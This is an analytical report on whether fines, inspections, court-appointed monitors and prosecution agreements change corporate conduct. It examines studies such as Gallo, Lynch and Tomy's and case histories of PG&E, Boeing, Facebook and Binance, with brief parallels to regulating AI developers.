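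*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) reports the strongest test of enforcement. California's workplace safety regulator chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection at random. The researchers compared 409 of these with 409 similar employers that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected employers later had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. Because the inspections were assigned at random, the improvement is very unlikely to reflect some other difference between the two groups. But inspectors can both fine an employer and point out hazards, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the threat of a penalty.

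Shimshack and Ward, by contrast, found that an extra inspection did much less than an extra fine. The two results are compatible because regulators already inspected each mill about once a year, while most workplaces in California go years without a visit. An additional inspection probably matters most to a company that is rarely inspected.

Effects are weaker across the wider literature. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson, Rorie and Alper, 2016) pooled the results of earlier studies on deterring corporate crime through new laws, punishments and regulatory measures such as inspections. Most measures had weak or uncertain effects when used alone, and combinations had the most consistent effect. The studies measured very different offences in different ways, so an average effect would mean little for any particular industry. The review is still a reason not to expect a cut of two-thirds everywhere.

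The mills and the banks may have responded differently partly because complying is easier for a mill. A mill can often avoid a violation by maintaining its equipment and being more careful, whereas Deutsche Bank and UBS Financial Services had to spend years replacing monitoring systems. The mills' regulators could also see within a month whether a fine had worked, while bank regulators can take years to find out.

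### Defensive compliance

A fine can also push a company towards defensive compliance, which is work that protects it from penalties but does little to prevent the harm the law addresses.

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts analysed banks that face a fine for failing to report a criminal transaction but usually nothing for reporting an innocent one. Suppose a report costs $100 to file, and a bank that fails to report a criminal payment has a 5% chance of a $1 million fine. Not reporting a criminal payment then costs the bank $50,000 on average, so the bank saves money by reporting any payment with more than a 0.2% chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $10 million, the threshold falls to 0.02%, and the bank will report even payments that are almost certainly innocent.

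Investigators have limited time, and they now have to find the real cases among many more reports. Takáts showed that raising fines beyond a certain point leads to more reports but less information. He suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report to discourage them from filing the weakest ones.

This is consistent with the Bank of America case, in which the bank reported too little, because a bank can report too much and too little at once. The threat of a fine affects what staff do with the alerts they see, but poor software or understaffed teams mean that they never look at others. A large fine for a missed report may therefore lead a bank to file many more reports before it improves its software, because filing a report is quick and cheap.

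Banks can also protect themselves by closing accounts. UK banks closed 343,000 in 2021/22, according to the IEA's *Debanked* (2024), a paper from a free-market think tank that is critical of the rules. In about half of these cases, the bank acted because it was unable to rule out that the account holder was laundering money or committing a similar offence. Some of those customers were surely criminals, but the figures do not show how many. A bank has a reason to close accounts on thin evidence, because it risks a fine if it keeps a money launderer and loses only a little revenue if it drops an honest customer. A criminal who loses an account can also try another bank, perhaps one with weaker controls.

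Pressure from regulators may also affect how a bank makes decisions. In the American Banker opinion article *Why do US banks persist in breaching AML regulations?*, Karataev argues that aggressive enforcement leads senior managers to pass important decisions to their deputies, who pass them to committees, so that nobody is clearly to blame and changes take longer. Karataev offers no data, but the argument would help explain why large banks with big compliance budgets take so long to fix compliance problems.

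California's SB 53 could encourage defensive compliance at AI developers. The law holds a developer to its own framework, so the developer can reduce its risk of a penalty by testing more or by promising less, and promising less is cheaper. Incident reporting raises the problem Takáts described. A developer risks a penalty for failing to report a serious incident but not for reporting a trivial one, so it has good reason to report both.

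## Do monitors change conduct, and does the change last?

A fined company can respond with paperwork alone, so a monitor is supposed to check that controls work as well as that they exist. Standard Chartered's monitor found unfinished repairs to the bank's controls, but nobody knows how that bank or HSBC would have behaved without a monitor. A better test compares companies that had to accept a monitor with companies that signed similar settlements without one. The main study of this kind found that monitored companies committed fewer violations while the monitor was there, with no clear difference afterwards.

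### Comparing companies with and without a monitor

*Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) examines 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that listed companies signed with the Justice Department between 2001 and 2019. Of these, 59 (31%) required a monitor, and 27 of the 59 came from foreign-bribery cases. Monitors stayed for 31 months on average. The paper also counts each company's violations in Violation Tracker, a database of corporate penalties compiled by the non-profit Good Jobs First, and finds 8,820 between 2000 and 2019. The average was 46 per company, but the median was 20 because a few companies had a great many.

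Companies with monitors had usually paid larger penalties and agreed to more changes than companies without them, so comparing the two groups directly would confuse the monitor's effect with those differences. Comparing each company only with its own past could mistake a general rise or fall in violations for the monitor's effect. Gallo and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which compared the change in violations at companies with monitors to the change at companies without them.

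In the simplest version, violations during the agreement were about 12% higher than in the years up to the end of the original offence at companies without a monitor, and about 14% lower at companies with one. The estimated effect of a monitor is therefore 23% fewer violations, since 86% of the old level is 23% below 112%. Nearly half of this effect comes from the rise at companies without monitors, which may have been chance.

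The method assumes that, without monitors, violations would have changed in the same way in both groups. Nobody can check this assumption directly, but it is more plausible because the two groups followed similar trends before the agreements.

| Companies compared | While the monitor was there | After the monitor left |
|---|---|---|
| All 193 agreements | 18% to 25% fewer violations | 3% to 10% fewer |
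| Grouped by similar features | 23% to 25% fewer | 10% to 14% fewer |
| Reweighted to look alike | 25% to 32% fewer | Between 9% fewer and 2% more |
| Matched on the wording of the agreement | 18% to 19% fewer | About 2% fewer |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant, so Gallo and colleagues concluded that violations returned to their earlier level. That is reasonable, but the estimates are imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, monitored companies had about 9% fewer violations afterwards, with a margin of error from roughly 26% fewer to 12% more. Much of the improvement could have lasted without the study detecting it.

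The effect is also small in absolute terms. An average of 46 violations over 20 years is a little over two a year, or about six during a typical monitorship. A cut of 18% to 25% would prevent one or two of those. Gallo and colleagues put the reduction at 8 to 12 because they applied the percentage to all 20 years.

Chicago Booth, the business school where Tomy works, wrote in a summary of a 2021 version of the study that monitors had reduced the likelihood of further illegal conduct by 18% to 25%. The study measured the number of violations, which can fall, for example from four a year to three, while a company continues to reoffend.

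### Other explanations for the drop

Prosecutors do not assign monitors at random. In the same study, companies that had reported their own offence were about 20 percentage points less likely to get a monitor, and companies with the largest payments were 33 to 42 points more likely to get one than those with the smallest. Companies with fewer independent directors were also more likely to get one, but size and profitability made no clear difference.

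To address this, the researchers made the two groups more alike in three ways. They compared companies within groups of similar size, payments and boards. They gave more weight to unmonitored companies that resembled the monitored ones. They also used software to pair agreements whose compliance requirements had similar wording, leaving out the passages about the monitor. With all three methods, they found fewer violations during the monitorship, although the result from matching wording was only weakly significant.

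In the comparison within similar groups, companies that later got a monitor already had 15% to 18% fewer violations between the end of the offence and the agreement. Most of these estimates were not statistically significant, but if they are right, part of the improvement began when the company was caught or came under investigation. The other comparisons show a much smaller early difference, or none.

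Other agencies might also pay less attention to a company while a monitor is there, so that recorded violations fall even if conduct doesn't improve. Gallo and colleagues found no significant drop in inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency. Among companies the agency had ever inspected, however, inspections fell by an estimated 23% during the monitorship, roughly the same as the drop in violations. This estimate narrowly missed the loosest usual threshold for significance. Inspections were still about 20% lower after the monitor left, which doesn't fit this explanation, because violations had supposedly risen again by then.

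The true improvement could also be larger than the measured one, because monitors find violations that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

A more serious problem is that Violation Tracker does not record when misconduct took place, as Shirley (2023) points out in *Crime and Punishment*. Shirley estimated that two to four years usually pass between the end of misconduct and its punishment, and therefore dated each violation two years before its case ended. Gallo and colleagues describe no such adjustment.

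If violations were counted by the year of the penalty, many of those recorded during a 31-month monitorship happened before the monitor arrived, and some of those recorded afterwards happened while the monitor was in place. The apparent relapse could partly be older conduct coming to light, which would reverse the usual interpretation. The error is probably small for workplace safety, where the federal regulator has six months to issue a citation, but it could be large for fraud.

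### Which violations fell

The study counted violations of any kind. Employment cases, which include pay and workplace safety, made up 37% of the total, and environmental cases 25%. Foreign bribery, the most common reason for a monitor, made up about 2%. An oil company with a monitor for bribery would therefore appear to relapse if it later paid a penalty for a spill.

When Gallo and colleagues left out violations of the same type as the original offence, their results hardly changed. The drop in violations therefore came mainly from types the monitor was not appointed to prevent. A monitor may make the whole company more careful, but the drop could also come from something else that happens at a company in serious trouble, such as selling off its riskier businesses.

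This makes it hard to tell from the study whether monitors stop companies from repeating a serious crime. Serious crimes are rare, so a count dominated by wage and pollution cases could fall by a quarter without any change in the risk of another bribery scheme.

Shirley looked at repeated federal crimes and found no significant extra effect from a monitor. Only 36 of the agreements in that study required a monitor, too few to detect a moderate effect on such a rare outcome.

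### The monitor's experience and length of stay

Of the 57 monitors whom Gallo and colleagues could identify, 86% had a law degree and 72% were former prosecutors. Only about a quarter had been a monitor before.

One study used software to measure how often words related to ethics and compliance came up in the question-and-answer part of companies' earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. During a monitorship, the frequency of these words rose by 24% to 28% compared with companies without a monitor.

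The paper reports that the increase did not last, but its estimates do not clearly show this. The gap between the two groups was as large after the monitor left as before, though the later estimate is less certain. The paper also concludes that monitors reduce violations by changing a company's norms. But the estimated effect through compliance talk is very small and positive, which taken literally would mean slightly more violations. Compliance talk is also a weak measure of behaviour, because investors are likely to ask more about compliance when a company has a monitor.

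Companies whose monitors were experienced or stayed longer kept talking more about compliance after the monitors left. Gallo and colleagues suggest that these monitors achieved more lasting change. But neither experience nor length of stay was significantly related to violations, though they note that they could easily have missed a relationship with so few monitorships.

Another weakness in the result for monitorship length is that companies with longer monitorships were already talking more about compliance before the agreement. Prosecutors may have given longer terms to companies where compliance was already a bigger issue, in which case the extra talk afterwards would not be due to the longer monitorship.

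### What monitors cost

Companies rarely disclose what they pay for monitorships. Gallo and colleagues estimate from press reports and conversations with lawyers that a monitorship costs $30 million to $50 million on average, or about 2% of the average company's net income. The monitor's own fees would account for $8 million to $11 million of that, assuming 31 months of full-time work at $1,500 to $2,000 an hour. The rest goes to the monitor's team of lawyers, accountants and consultants.

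If a monitorship prevents one or two violations, each costs at least $15 million to prevent. That is too much to spend on preventing a wage dispute, so the case for monitors depends on their preventing rare and very serious violations, which the study could not measure well.

Monitorships may also reduce innovation. After the monitor left, monitored companies applied for about 43% fewer patents than the others, and the estimated market value of their patents was 56% lower. (The paper's text gives the first figure as 43 patents, but the calculation is in logarithms and works out to 43%.) During the monitorship, they spent less on research and development, by about 1.1% of their total assets.

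Gallo and colleagues suggest that monitored companies avoid risky projects, and that this drawback may explain why managers lose interest in compliance once the monitor leaves. All three results are only weakly significant, and a company could cut research after a serious scandal for other reasons. A regulator might want an AI developer to be somewhat cautious about risky projects, but a patent count does not distinguish dangerous projects from useful ones.

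### Do the agreements work without a monitor?

Most companies that sign a deferred or non-prosecution agreement never have a monitor, so it also matters whether the agreements themselves change conduct. Shirley compared 127 such agreements with 85 guilty pleas by US listed companies between 2001 and 2018. After an agreement, a company was about 14 percentage points less likely in a given year to commit a crime that prosecutors later punished, while guilty pleas were followed by no change.

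Shirley suggests that the required reforms explain the difference, since prosecutors usually ask for a compliance programme in an agreement but not in a plea. But the two groups had committed different crimes. Of 43 foreign-bribery cases, 38 ended in an agreement, while 30 of 34 environmental cases ended in a plea. The measure also seems to count the original offence. A bribery scheme may run for years, while a spill may happen in a day, so companies that had paid bribes started with more years of crime and had more room to improve.

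Among financial crimes alone, the estimated drop was slightly larger after guilty pleas (21 points) than after agreements (18 points). Only 18 of those cases ended in a plea, so the estimate for pleas is very uncertain, but it provides no evidence that agreements work better. The follow-up is also short. Shirley included settlements up to 2016 and conduct up to 2018, and many crimes from the last years would not have been discovered by the time of the study.

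Results for less serious violations were in the opposite direction. The chance of a regulatory violation rose by about 7 percentage points after an agreement and did not change after a guilty plea. Shirley presents this as evidence that companies with agreements do worse on regulatory violations, but the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant. Among financial crimes, the rise was larger after a plea than after an agreement.

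*The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance* (De Franco, Small and Wahid, 2019) looks at business results rather than conduct. It compares 109 companies that signed an agreement with 496 that the government had taken to court. Three years later, the companies with agreements had share returns 21 percentage points lower than the others, and their sales growth and staff growth were each about 11 points lower.

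De Franco and colleagues found no sign that agreements protect employees and shareholders from the effects of a conviction, which is a reason prosecutors often give for using them. The comparison is uneven, though, because they tracked one group from the settlement and the other from the start of the lawsuit. The second group came from a database of lawsuits brought by government agencies, so it probably includes civil cases.

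Lower sales could even be a sign of reform, because a company that won contracts by paying bribes should lose some of them when it stops. The study cannot separate this effect from the cost of lawyers and compliance staff, so it does not show whether the companies behaved better.

### Binance

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance is a recent test of monitors at a fast-growing technology company. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to failing to run an effective anti-money-laundering programme, operating without a licence and breaking US sanctions. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion, a total that overlaps with FinCEN's $3.4 billion penalty. The Justice Department said Binance had caused nearly $900 million in trades between users in the United States and users in Iran. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty and resigned as chief executive.

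Binance's settlement required two monitors, one reporting to the Justice Department for three years and the other to FinCEN for five. Few companies have faced a very large penalty, a conviction, a change of leadership and two outside teams checking their reforms all at once. Binance would not have qualified for Gallo and colleagues' sample because it pleaded guilty.

Binance negotiated in 2025 to end its monitoring early, but Daodu reported a year later that the company still had a monitor. By then the Justice Department was investigating whether Binance had violated sanctions on Iran again. As of October 2026, prosecutors had not charged anyone in that inquiry.

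A proven breach would be the same kind of violation Binance admitted in 2023, but it would count against the monitors only if they had started work before the transactions took place.

The case also shows the risk of ending a monitorship early. If the department had released Binance from its monitorship in 2025, it would have had one less source of information when the new questions arose. That loss would matter even if the inquiry finds nothing, because the monitor's records could help clear the company.

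### Should monitors stay longer?

If violations do return when the monitor leaves, monitors are effective as supervisors but fail at the task the Justice Department gives them, which is to leave behind a working compliance programme. The effect of a fine can fade too, as it did within two years at the paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied.

The study by Gallo and colleagues gives little reason to think that an extra year or two would make the improvement permanent. Three quarters of the monitorships lasted no more than 36 months, so the data cannot show the effect of five or ten years of monitoring. After five years with a monitor, HSBC still had inadequate monitoring software in Britain.

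Each extra year of a monitorship would also cost roughly $12 million to $19 million at the average rate. Monitors earn fees for as long as they stay, so they have a financial reason to find that a company is not ready for the monitorship to end.

Longer agreements can also weaken the threat of prosecution that enforces them. Grenadier and Grenadier (2024) point out in *An Equilibrium Model of Deferred Prosecution Agreements* that breaking an agreement may look far worse than keeping it when a company signs, but that witnesses may later leave and evidence may go stale, making a trial less frightening than, for example, another two years of obligations. The option to break the agreement is therefore more valuable to the company when the agreement is long and the outcome of a prosecution is uncertain.

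Permanent changes to how a company is run may have a longer-lasting effect on conduct than monitors do. In the main comparison by Gallo and colleagues, companies whose agreements required board changes, such as a new committee or independent directors, had about 19% fewer violations during the agreement and 15% fewer afterwards. The later reduction is only weakly significant, and prosecutors did not choose these companies at random. But a new committee costs far less than a monitor and does not end after three years, as a monitor's term does.

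The fading effect is therefore a better argument for continuing supervision than for abolishing monitors or adding a year to each term. Bank examiners already work this way, although permanent supervision has not prevented every failure at the large banks. A monitor could do the intensive work at the start, and a smaller team could then make unannounced visits every few months. Continuing supervision matters more for companies whose products change quickly. A monitor might approve an AI developer's testing programme one year, and the developer might release a model the next year that the tests were not designed for.

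## Fines and monitors where safety or privacy was at stake: PG&E, Boeing and Facebook

The averages that Gallo and colleagues calculated reveal little about rare disasters. Single cases can reveal more, because fires and air accidents leave a public record of what a company did. Court filings and inspection data show which parts of PG&E's, Boeing's and Facebook's conduct changed, and when. Like the cases of the large banks, though, these three cannot show how often enforcement fails.

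### PG&E: a gas explosion and a $3 million fine

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies power to about 16 million people in northern California. On 9 September 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, killing eight people, injuring 58 and destroying 38 homes. Federal investigators blamed the company and lax oversight by its state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission.

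The commission imposed its $1.6 billion penalty in April 2015. Knickmeyer (2015), in *California regulators vote to penalize PG&E $1.6 billion*, reported that only $300 million of this was a fine paid to the state. Shareholders had to spend $850 million on pipeline safety, and customers received $400 million in bill credits. The total equalled PG&E's earnings for 2014, a far heavier burden than most bank penalties have been. Even so, the commission's president, Michael Picker, said that PG&E was big enough to shrug off financial penalties and that safety citations against it were rising.

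The criminal case, by contrast, brought a small fine and a great deal of supervision. In August 2016 a jury convicted PG&E of five violations of pipeline safety law and one count of obstructing the federal investigation. Prosecutors had originally sought $562 million, according to KQED, but the judge imposed $3 million, less than a day's profit. That was the legal maximum for the convictions, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program*. The judge also ordered the maximum five years of probation, with a monitor to oversee the company's compliance. PG&E had to advertise its crimes in newspapers and on television, and senior staff had to do at least 2,000 hours of community service.

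The monitor started with 15 technical requirements for the gas business. One required PG&E to pressure-test at least 500 miles of pipeline in 2017 and 2018. The company tested 540 miles, and the monitor's team attended several tests and checked the mileage. PG&E also adapted 397 miles for internal inspection tools, against a requirement of about 300. In its final report, published with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Request for Critiques* (2021), the monitor called the progress in gas "sustained and substantial". No pipeline explosion had killed or injured a customer since 2010.

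The miles of tested pipe are better evidence of improvement than the lack of explosions, because they directly measure work done. Some of the reforms began before probation, under a chief executive who joined in 2011, so the monitor cannot have caused all of them.

### Fires outside the monitor's brief

The worst harm during probation came from PG&E's electricity business, which the monitor's original instructions did not cover. In October 2017, less than nine months after the sentence, fires that state investigators attributed to PG&E equipment killed 22 people. In November 2018 the Camp Fire destroyed the town of Paradise and killed 84. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

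Judge William Alsup, who had taken over the case, extended the monitor's work to wildfires in late 2018 and early 2019. AIG's monitor may also have had too narrow a brief.

In April 2019 Alsup ordered PG&E to obey the laws on clearing trees near power lines, meet the targets in its wildfire plan and accept unannounced inspections. He also barred it from paying dividends until it had caught up with the tree work. That summer the monitor's inspectors checked 130 miles of line on which PG&E said it had done extra clearance. More than half of the segments fell short of the company's own standard. PG&E rewrote its instructions and its training, and by autumn 98.6% of the trees inspectors checked met the standard. In 2021 the figure was 99.5%.

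PG&E's lines run past millions of trees, so even a nearly perfect record can leave many hazards. The monitor estimated that workers missed about 60,000 dangerous or overgrown trees in 2021 across the areas with the highest fire risk.

The monitor's most useful discovery was that PG&E was largely meeting the targets that state regulators had approved while doing the work in the wrong places. The targets counted miles of line cleared, and a mile in a fairly safe area counted as much as a mile in a dangerous one. The monitor told the court about this in October 2020, and the company changed its priorities:

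| Year | Share of extra tree clearance in the riskiest 10% of areas |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 18.6% |
| 2020 | 6.3% |
| 2021 | More than 80% |

This is a clear example of a monitor changing what a company does in practice. A regulator that looked only at the mileage would have found no problem in any of the three years. PG&E also counted lines it was rebuilding after fires towards its target for strengthening the network. The monitor calculated that without those lines, PG&E would have missed the target in 2019 and 2020.

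Other work did not improve. Among the distribution poles and similar structures that the monitor rechecked, PG&E's inspectors had overlooked faults on 12% in 2019 and 27% in 2021. More than 500,000 repair orders were still open in late 2021. PG&E had five chief executives and at least 45 directors during the monitorship, and the monitor thought this turnover made it much harder to change the company's habits.

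### Switching off the power

In dry, windy weather a power company can prevent fires by switching off the lines most likely to start one. PG&E had no programme for this when probation began. After the 2017 fires Alsup proposed ordering one, but the company resisted strongly, partly because its customers depended on electricity. Alsup urged it instead, and PG&E then adopted its own programme. In 2019, the first year of widespread shutoffs, none of its local distribution lines caused a fire in the windstorms, but one of its high-voltage transmission lines started a large fire.

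After customers complained about the outages, PG&E loosened its criteria for shutting off lines. In September 2020 a tree fell on a live line and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. Alsup blamed the looser criteria. PG&E said its 2020 computer models had not indicated a shutoff there, but its improved 2021 models would have.

The Dixie Fire of July 2021 followed a similar pattern. At dawn PG&E learned that a dam and a road tunnel had lost power, which could mean a tree was leaning on a live wire. The line's only other customer was a railway with battery backup for its signals. PG&E left the line on for almost ten hours while its staff tried to reach the fault, and by the time they arrived the tree had caught fire. The fire burned more than 960,000 acres.

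Fifteen days later, without being told to by a regulator, PG&E began changing the settings on its equipment so that lines in dangerous areas would cut out much faster after a disturbance. According to PG&E's *Response to Request for a Final Report* (2021), reportable ignitions on the lines with the new settings fell by about 80% compared with the previous three years. The monitor put the fall at 46% across all the high-risk areas, including lines that still had the old settings. Alsup welcomed the change, which he said would have prevented the Dixie Fire, and asked why it had taken a catastrophe to bring it about.

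### Two accounts of probation

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (January 2022), Alsup wrote that the court had tried to rehabilitate PG&E and "must acknowledge failure". By his count, the company had started at least 31 wildfires while on probation, burned nearly 1.5 million acres and killed 113 people. The death toll appears slightly too high, because the monitor's list of wildfire victims also has 113 names but includes two people who died in a 2015 fire, before probation began.

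Alsup saw two main causes. PG&E had for decades left tree inspection to outside contractors, which saved money and gave it someone to blame in court. It also preferred to keep the power on until it knew of a fire or an imminent danger. He wanted the company to hire its own inspectors and had come to think it should be broken up. According to ABC10, he had invited prosecutors to ask for a longer probation, but they declined. PG&E received a state safety certificate as its probation ended, because it had met the statutory requirements (Dalton, 2022, *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate*).

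PG&E described the same five years as a period of rapid improvement under worsening conditions. It said it had spent about $12 billion on wildfire safety and had raised its yearly spending on tree work from about $440 million to $1.4 billion. It had replaced its board and senior managers. Areas of high fire threat had grown from about 15% of its territory in 2012 to more than half, and the 2021 drought had left vegetation drier than kiln-dried timber in places. Alsup answered that drought was a reason to clear trees faster. The weather makes the number of deaths a poor measure of PG&E's efforts, but it does not explain why the company did its extra clearing in the safer areas first.

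PG&E was also under heavy financial pressure during its probation. Its debts to fire victims pushed it into bankruptcy in January 2019, and it later agreed to pay victims, insurers and local governments about $25.5 billion, more than 8,000 times the criminal fine. Any improvement after 2019 could be due as much to these payments as to the judge and the monitor.

### PG&E since 2022

A new monitor, the consulting firm Filsinger Energy Partners, started work two days after PG&E's probation ended, under a contract that California's regulator had approved. The firm publishes a report about every six months. It also monitors PG&E for local prosecutors, partly because of the Dixie Fire, according to its *Sonoma Second Annual Compliance Report* (2024).

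Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026) counted 879 ignitions from PG&E equipment in 2025, down from a peak of 1,382 in 2021. The equipment started no fire larger than 100 acres in 2025. Over three years, PG&E's fires killed or injured no one and destroyed no buildings.

The weather was milder in 2025, but the rate of ignitions has stayed close to its lowest level since 2022 even after adjusting for dangerous conditions. PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) attributes the recent decline mainly to the shutoffs and the faster settings. These measures also leave customers without power for longer. Excluding the days with the worst disruption, the average customer lost power for 96 minutes in 2015, 276 in 2024 and 224 in 2025.

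PG&E has become much better at cutting the power when something goes wrong, but repairs still lag and some of the slower work of preventing faults remains undone. A clamp that the company had installed badly caused one of the ignitions in 2025. PG&E had ordered the repair in 2021, and staff had looked at the clamp again three times without raising the repair's priority. The company also spent about $43,000 of the $6.9 million that regulators had authorised for replacing substation batteries before they failed.

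### Boeing: $2.5 billion and no monitor

Faulty flight-control software played a central part in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that it had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, about that software, and it signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. The settlement was worth more than $2.5 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy* (2021), but the criminal fine was only $243.6 million, about a tenth of that. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines, and $500 million went to the families of the dead.

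The department did not require an independent monitor. It reasoned that a few individuals had concealed the information and that the misconduct was not pervasive, according to PubK Group. Boeing would instead report on its own progress. The victims' families asked a federal judge to add a monitor, but he ruled against them in February 2023, Compliance Week reported.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to end, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, without causing any deaths. The panel, a door plug, filled the space for an exit the airline did not need. Four bolts that should have held it in place were missing, according to Aviacionaldia's *Boeing receives FAA authorization to increase 737 MAX production* (2025). Accident investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had taken the plug out to repair rivets and that the company had no record of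 the removal.

The door plug failure involved careless assembly, whereas the case Boeing settled in 2021 was about lying to a regulator. In May 2024 prosecutors did find that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement, but for failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing said it had kept its promises.

A monitor might not have found the missing bolts either. One appointed in 2021 to review Boeing's fraud controls would probably not have been responsible for checking the assembly line, just as PG&E's monitor was not at first responsible for wildfires.

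In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. It would have paid another $243.6 million, the same amount as in 2021, according to Fortune (2024), and spent at least $455 million on compliance and safety. It would also have accepted a monitor and three years of probation. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea in December because he objected to a clause about diversity in the choice of the monitor and to the small role the deal gave the court.

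The two sides then signed a non-prosecution agreement on 29 May 2025 (Boeing, 2025). Boeing avoided a conviction and a monitor, and agreed to hire a compliance consultant. The total cost was about $1.1 billion, including more money for the families. The U.S. Department of Justice credited Boeing with "considerable steps" to improve its programme during the earlier agreement, which the department had accused the company of breaching. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 but made clear that he disagreed with the deal. By then, 22 months after the accident, no monitor had entered the company.

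### The limit on 737 production

The FAA moved much faster. Nineteen days after the accident, it announced that it would not let Boeing increase production of the 737 MAX, which capped output at 38 aircraft a month. It also put more inspectors into the factories. The FAA could do this without proving a crime because Boeing needs its approval to build aircraft.

Before the FAA would raise the limit, Boeing had to convince it that the company could build more aircraft safely. Boeing wrote a safety and quality plan and agreed on indicators such as the hours workers spent redoing faulty work and the number of parts that arrived late. In October 2025, after its inspectors had extensively reviewed the production lines, the FAA allowed Boeing to build 42 aircraft a month, according to Fortune (2025).

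Before the next increase, to 47 aircraft a month, Boeing tested its production system at that rate and then went through a final FAA review, according to AviationPros' *FAA approves Boeing's next Max production increase, CEO Ortberg says*. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, announced the increase on 27 May 2026 and expected to reach the new rate within a couple of months, according to the company's *737 'off and rolling' toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026).

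Accounts differ on whether a fixed limit still existed by then. AirInsight's *737 MAX* (2026) reports that the FAA replaced the limit in March 2026 with supervision based on Boeing's performance, and that Boeing's next target is 53 a month. An FAA spokesperson said in May that inspectors had reviewed the production lines before the latest increase, so the agency was evidently still checking each increase.

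Making 47 aircraft a month instead of 38 adds 108 a year, and airlines pay most of the price on delivery. This gave Boeing a strong financial reason to satisfy the FAA quickly, which its $243.6 million fine had not done.

The limit may explain only part of the improvement. Boeing's output in 2024 was well below 38 a month, partly because a strike stopped its factories for weeks, so the limit had little direct effect for much of that year. Boeing also changed its chief executive in August 2024, and airlines were pressing it to fix its quality problems. Outsiders cannot check the indicators in detail.

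The FAA was also partly responsible for the problem. Accident investigators concluded in 2025 that its inspections had failed to make Boeing deal with repeated faults in how workers removed and replaced parts. The agency has been slower to approve new versions of the MAX since the crashes. It certified the smallest, the MAX 7, in August 2026 after almost a decade of review, and said it had required design changes and further tests where necessary (FAA, 2026).

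### Facebook: outside assessors and a $5 billion penalty

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Facebook in 2011 of deceiving users about who could see their information. The case ended in an order that took effect in 2012 and required Facebook to have a privacy programme, with an outside assessment of it every two years for 20 years. Facebook paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind.

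Facebook paid the accounting firm PwC to carry out the assessments. In its report on the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Yet Facebook had known since December 2015 that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The data covered up to 87 million people, most of whom had never used the app. In March 2018, journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee made the scale of this public.

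In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook for violating the 2012 order. It was almost 20 times larger than any earlier privacy penalty in the world and equalled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, three times the percentage in the EU AI Act's cap for general-purpose models.

Facebook's shares rose by almost 2% on 12 July, when newspapers reported that the commissioners had approved the settlement, which added roughly $10 billion to the company's value. Investors had known since April that Facebook expected to pay between $3 billion and $5 billion, so the rise probably reflected relief that the FTC had not restricted its advertising business. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, and one of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left in place the business model that had caused the violations.

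The settlement did change how Facebook was supervised. The company had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify its compliance every quarter. A false certification could expose him personally to civil and criminal penalties. A new assessor would have to gather its own evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers told it, and the FTC could remove an assessor it found unsatisfactory. The company, renamed Meta in 2021, said it had spent $5.5 billion on its privacy programme by early 2023.

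In May 2023 the FTC announced that the new assessor had found many gaps and weaknesses in that programme, serious enough to pose substantial risks to the public. The agency also accused Facebook of misleading parents about an app for children. Because the new assessor was stricter, its worse findings are more likely to mean that PwC's method had missed a good deal than that Facebook's conduct had deteriorated.

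The FTC then proposed to bar Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, and from releasing new or changed products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme complied with the order. That would have given the assessor a power similar to the FAA's hold over Boeing's output. Meta called the proposal a political stunt and sued. Federal courts refused to halt the proceeding in 2023 and 2024, but the FTC had not adopted the proposal when Lina Khan, the chair who made it, left in January 2025. The order from the 2019 settlement is due to last until 2040.

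### Seeing the hazard and stopping the work

People inside the companies usually saw the hazard first. In October 2020 PG&E's monitor found a tree that a power line had singed. An inspector had twice marked it for urgent work but had no access to the database that issued the work orders, so nobody cut it. At Boeing, the workers who opened the door plug knew they had done so, but the next team had no record of this. Facebook's staff knew about the leaked data for more than two years before the public learned its extent. An outsider who reviews policies and interviews managers can easily miss such problems. PG&E's monitor found them by sending inspectors into the field without notice.

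The responses took very different amounts of time:

| Event | Response | Who decided | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Bruno explosion, September 2010 | $1.6 billion penalty | State regulator | 4 years 7 months |
| San Bruno explosion, September 2010 | Sentence with a monitor | Federal judge | 6 years 4 months |
| California fires, October 2017 | Wildfire conditions added to probation | Federal judge | 18 months |
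| Dixie Fire, July 2021 | Faster power cut-offs | PG&E | 15 days |
| Reports on Cambridge Analytica, March 2018 | $5 billion penalty | FTC | 16 months |
| Boeing door plug, January 2024 | Limit on 737 output | FAA | 19 days |
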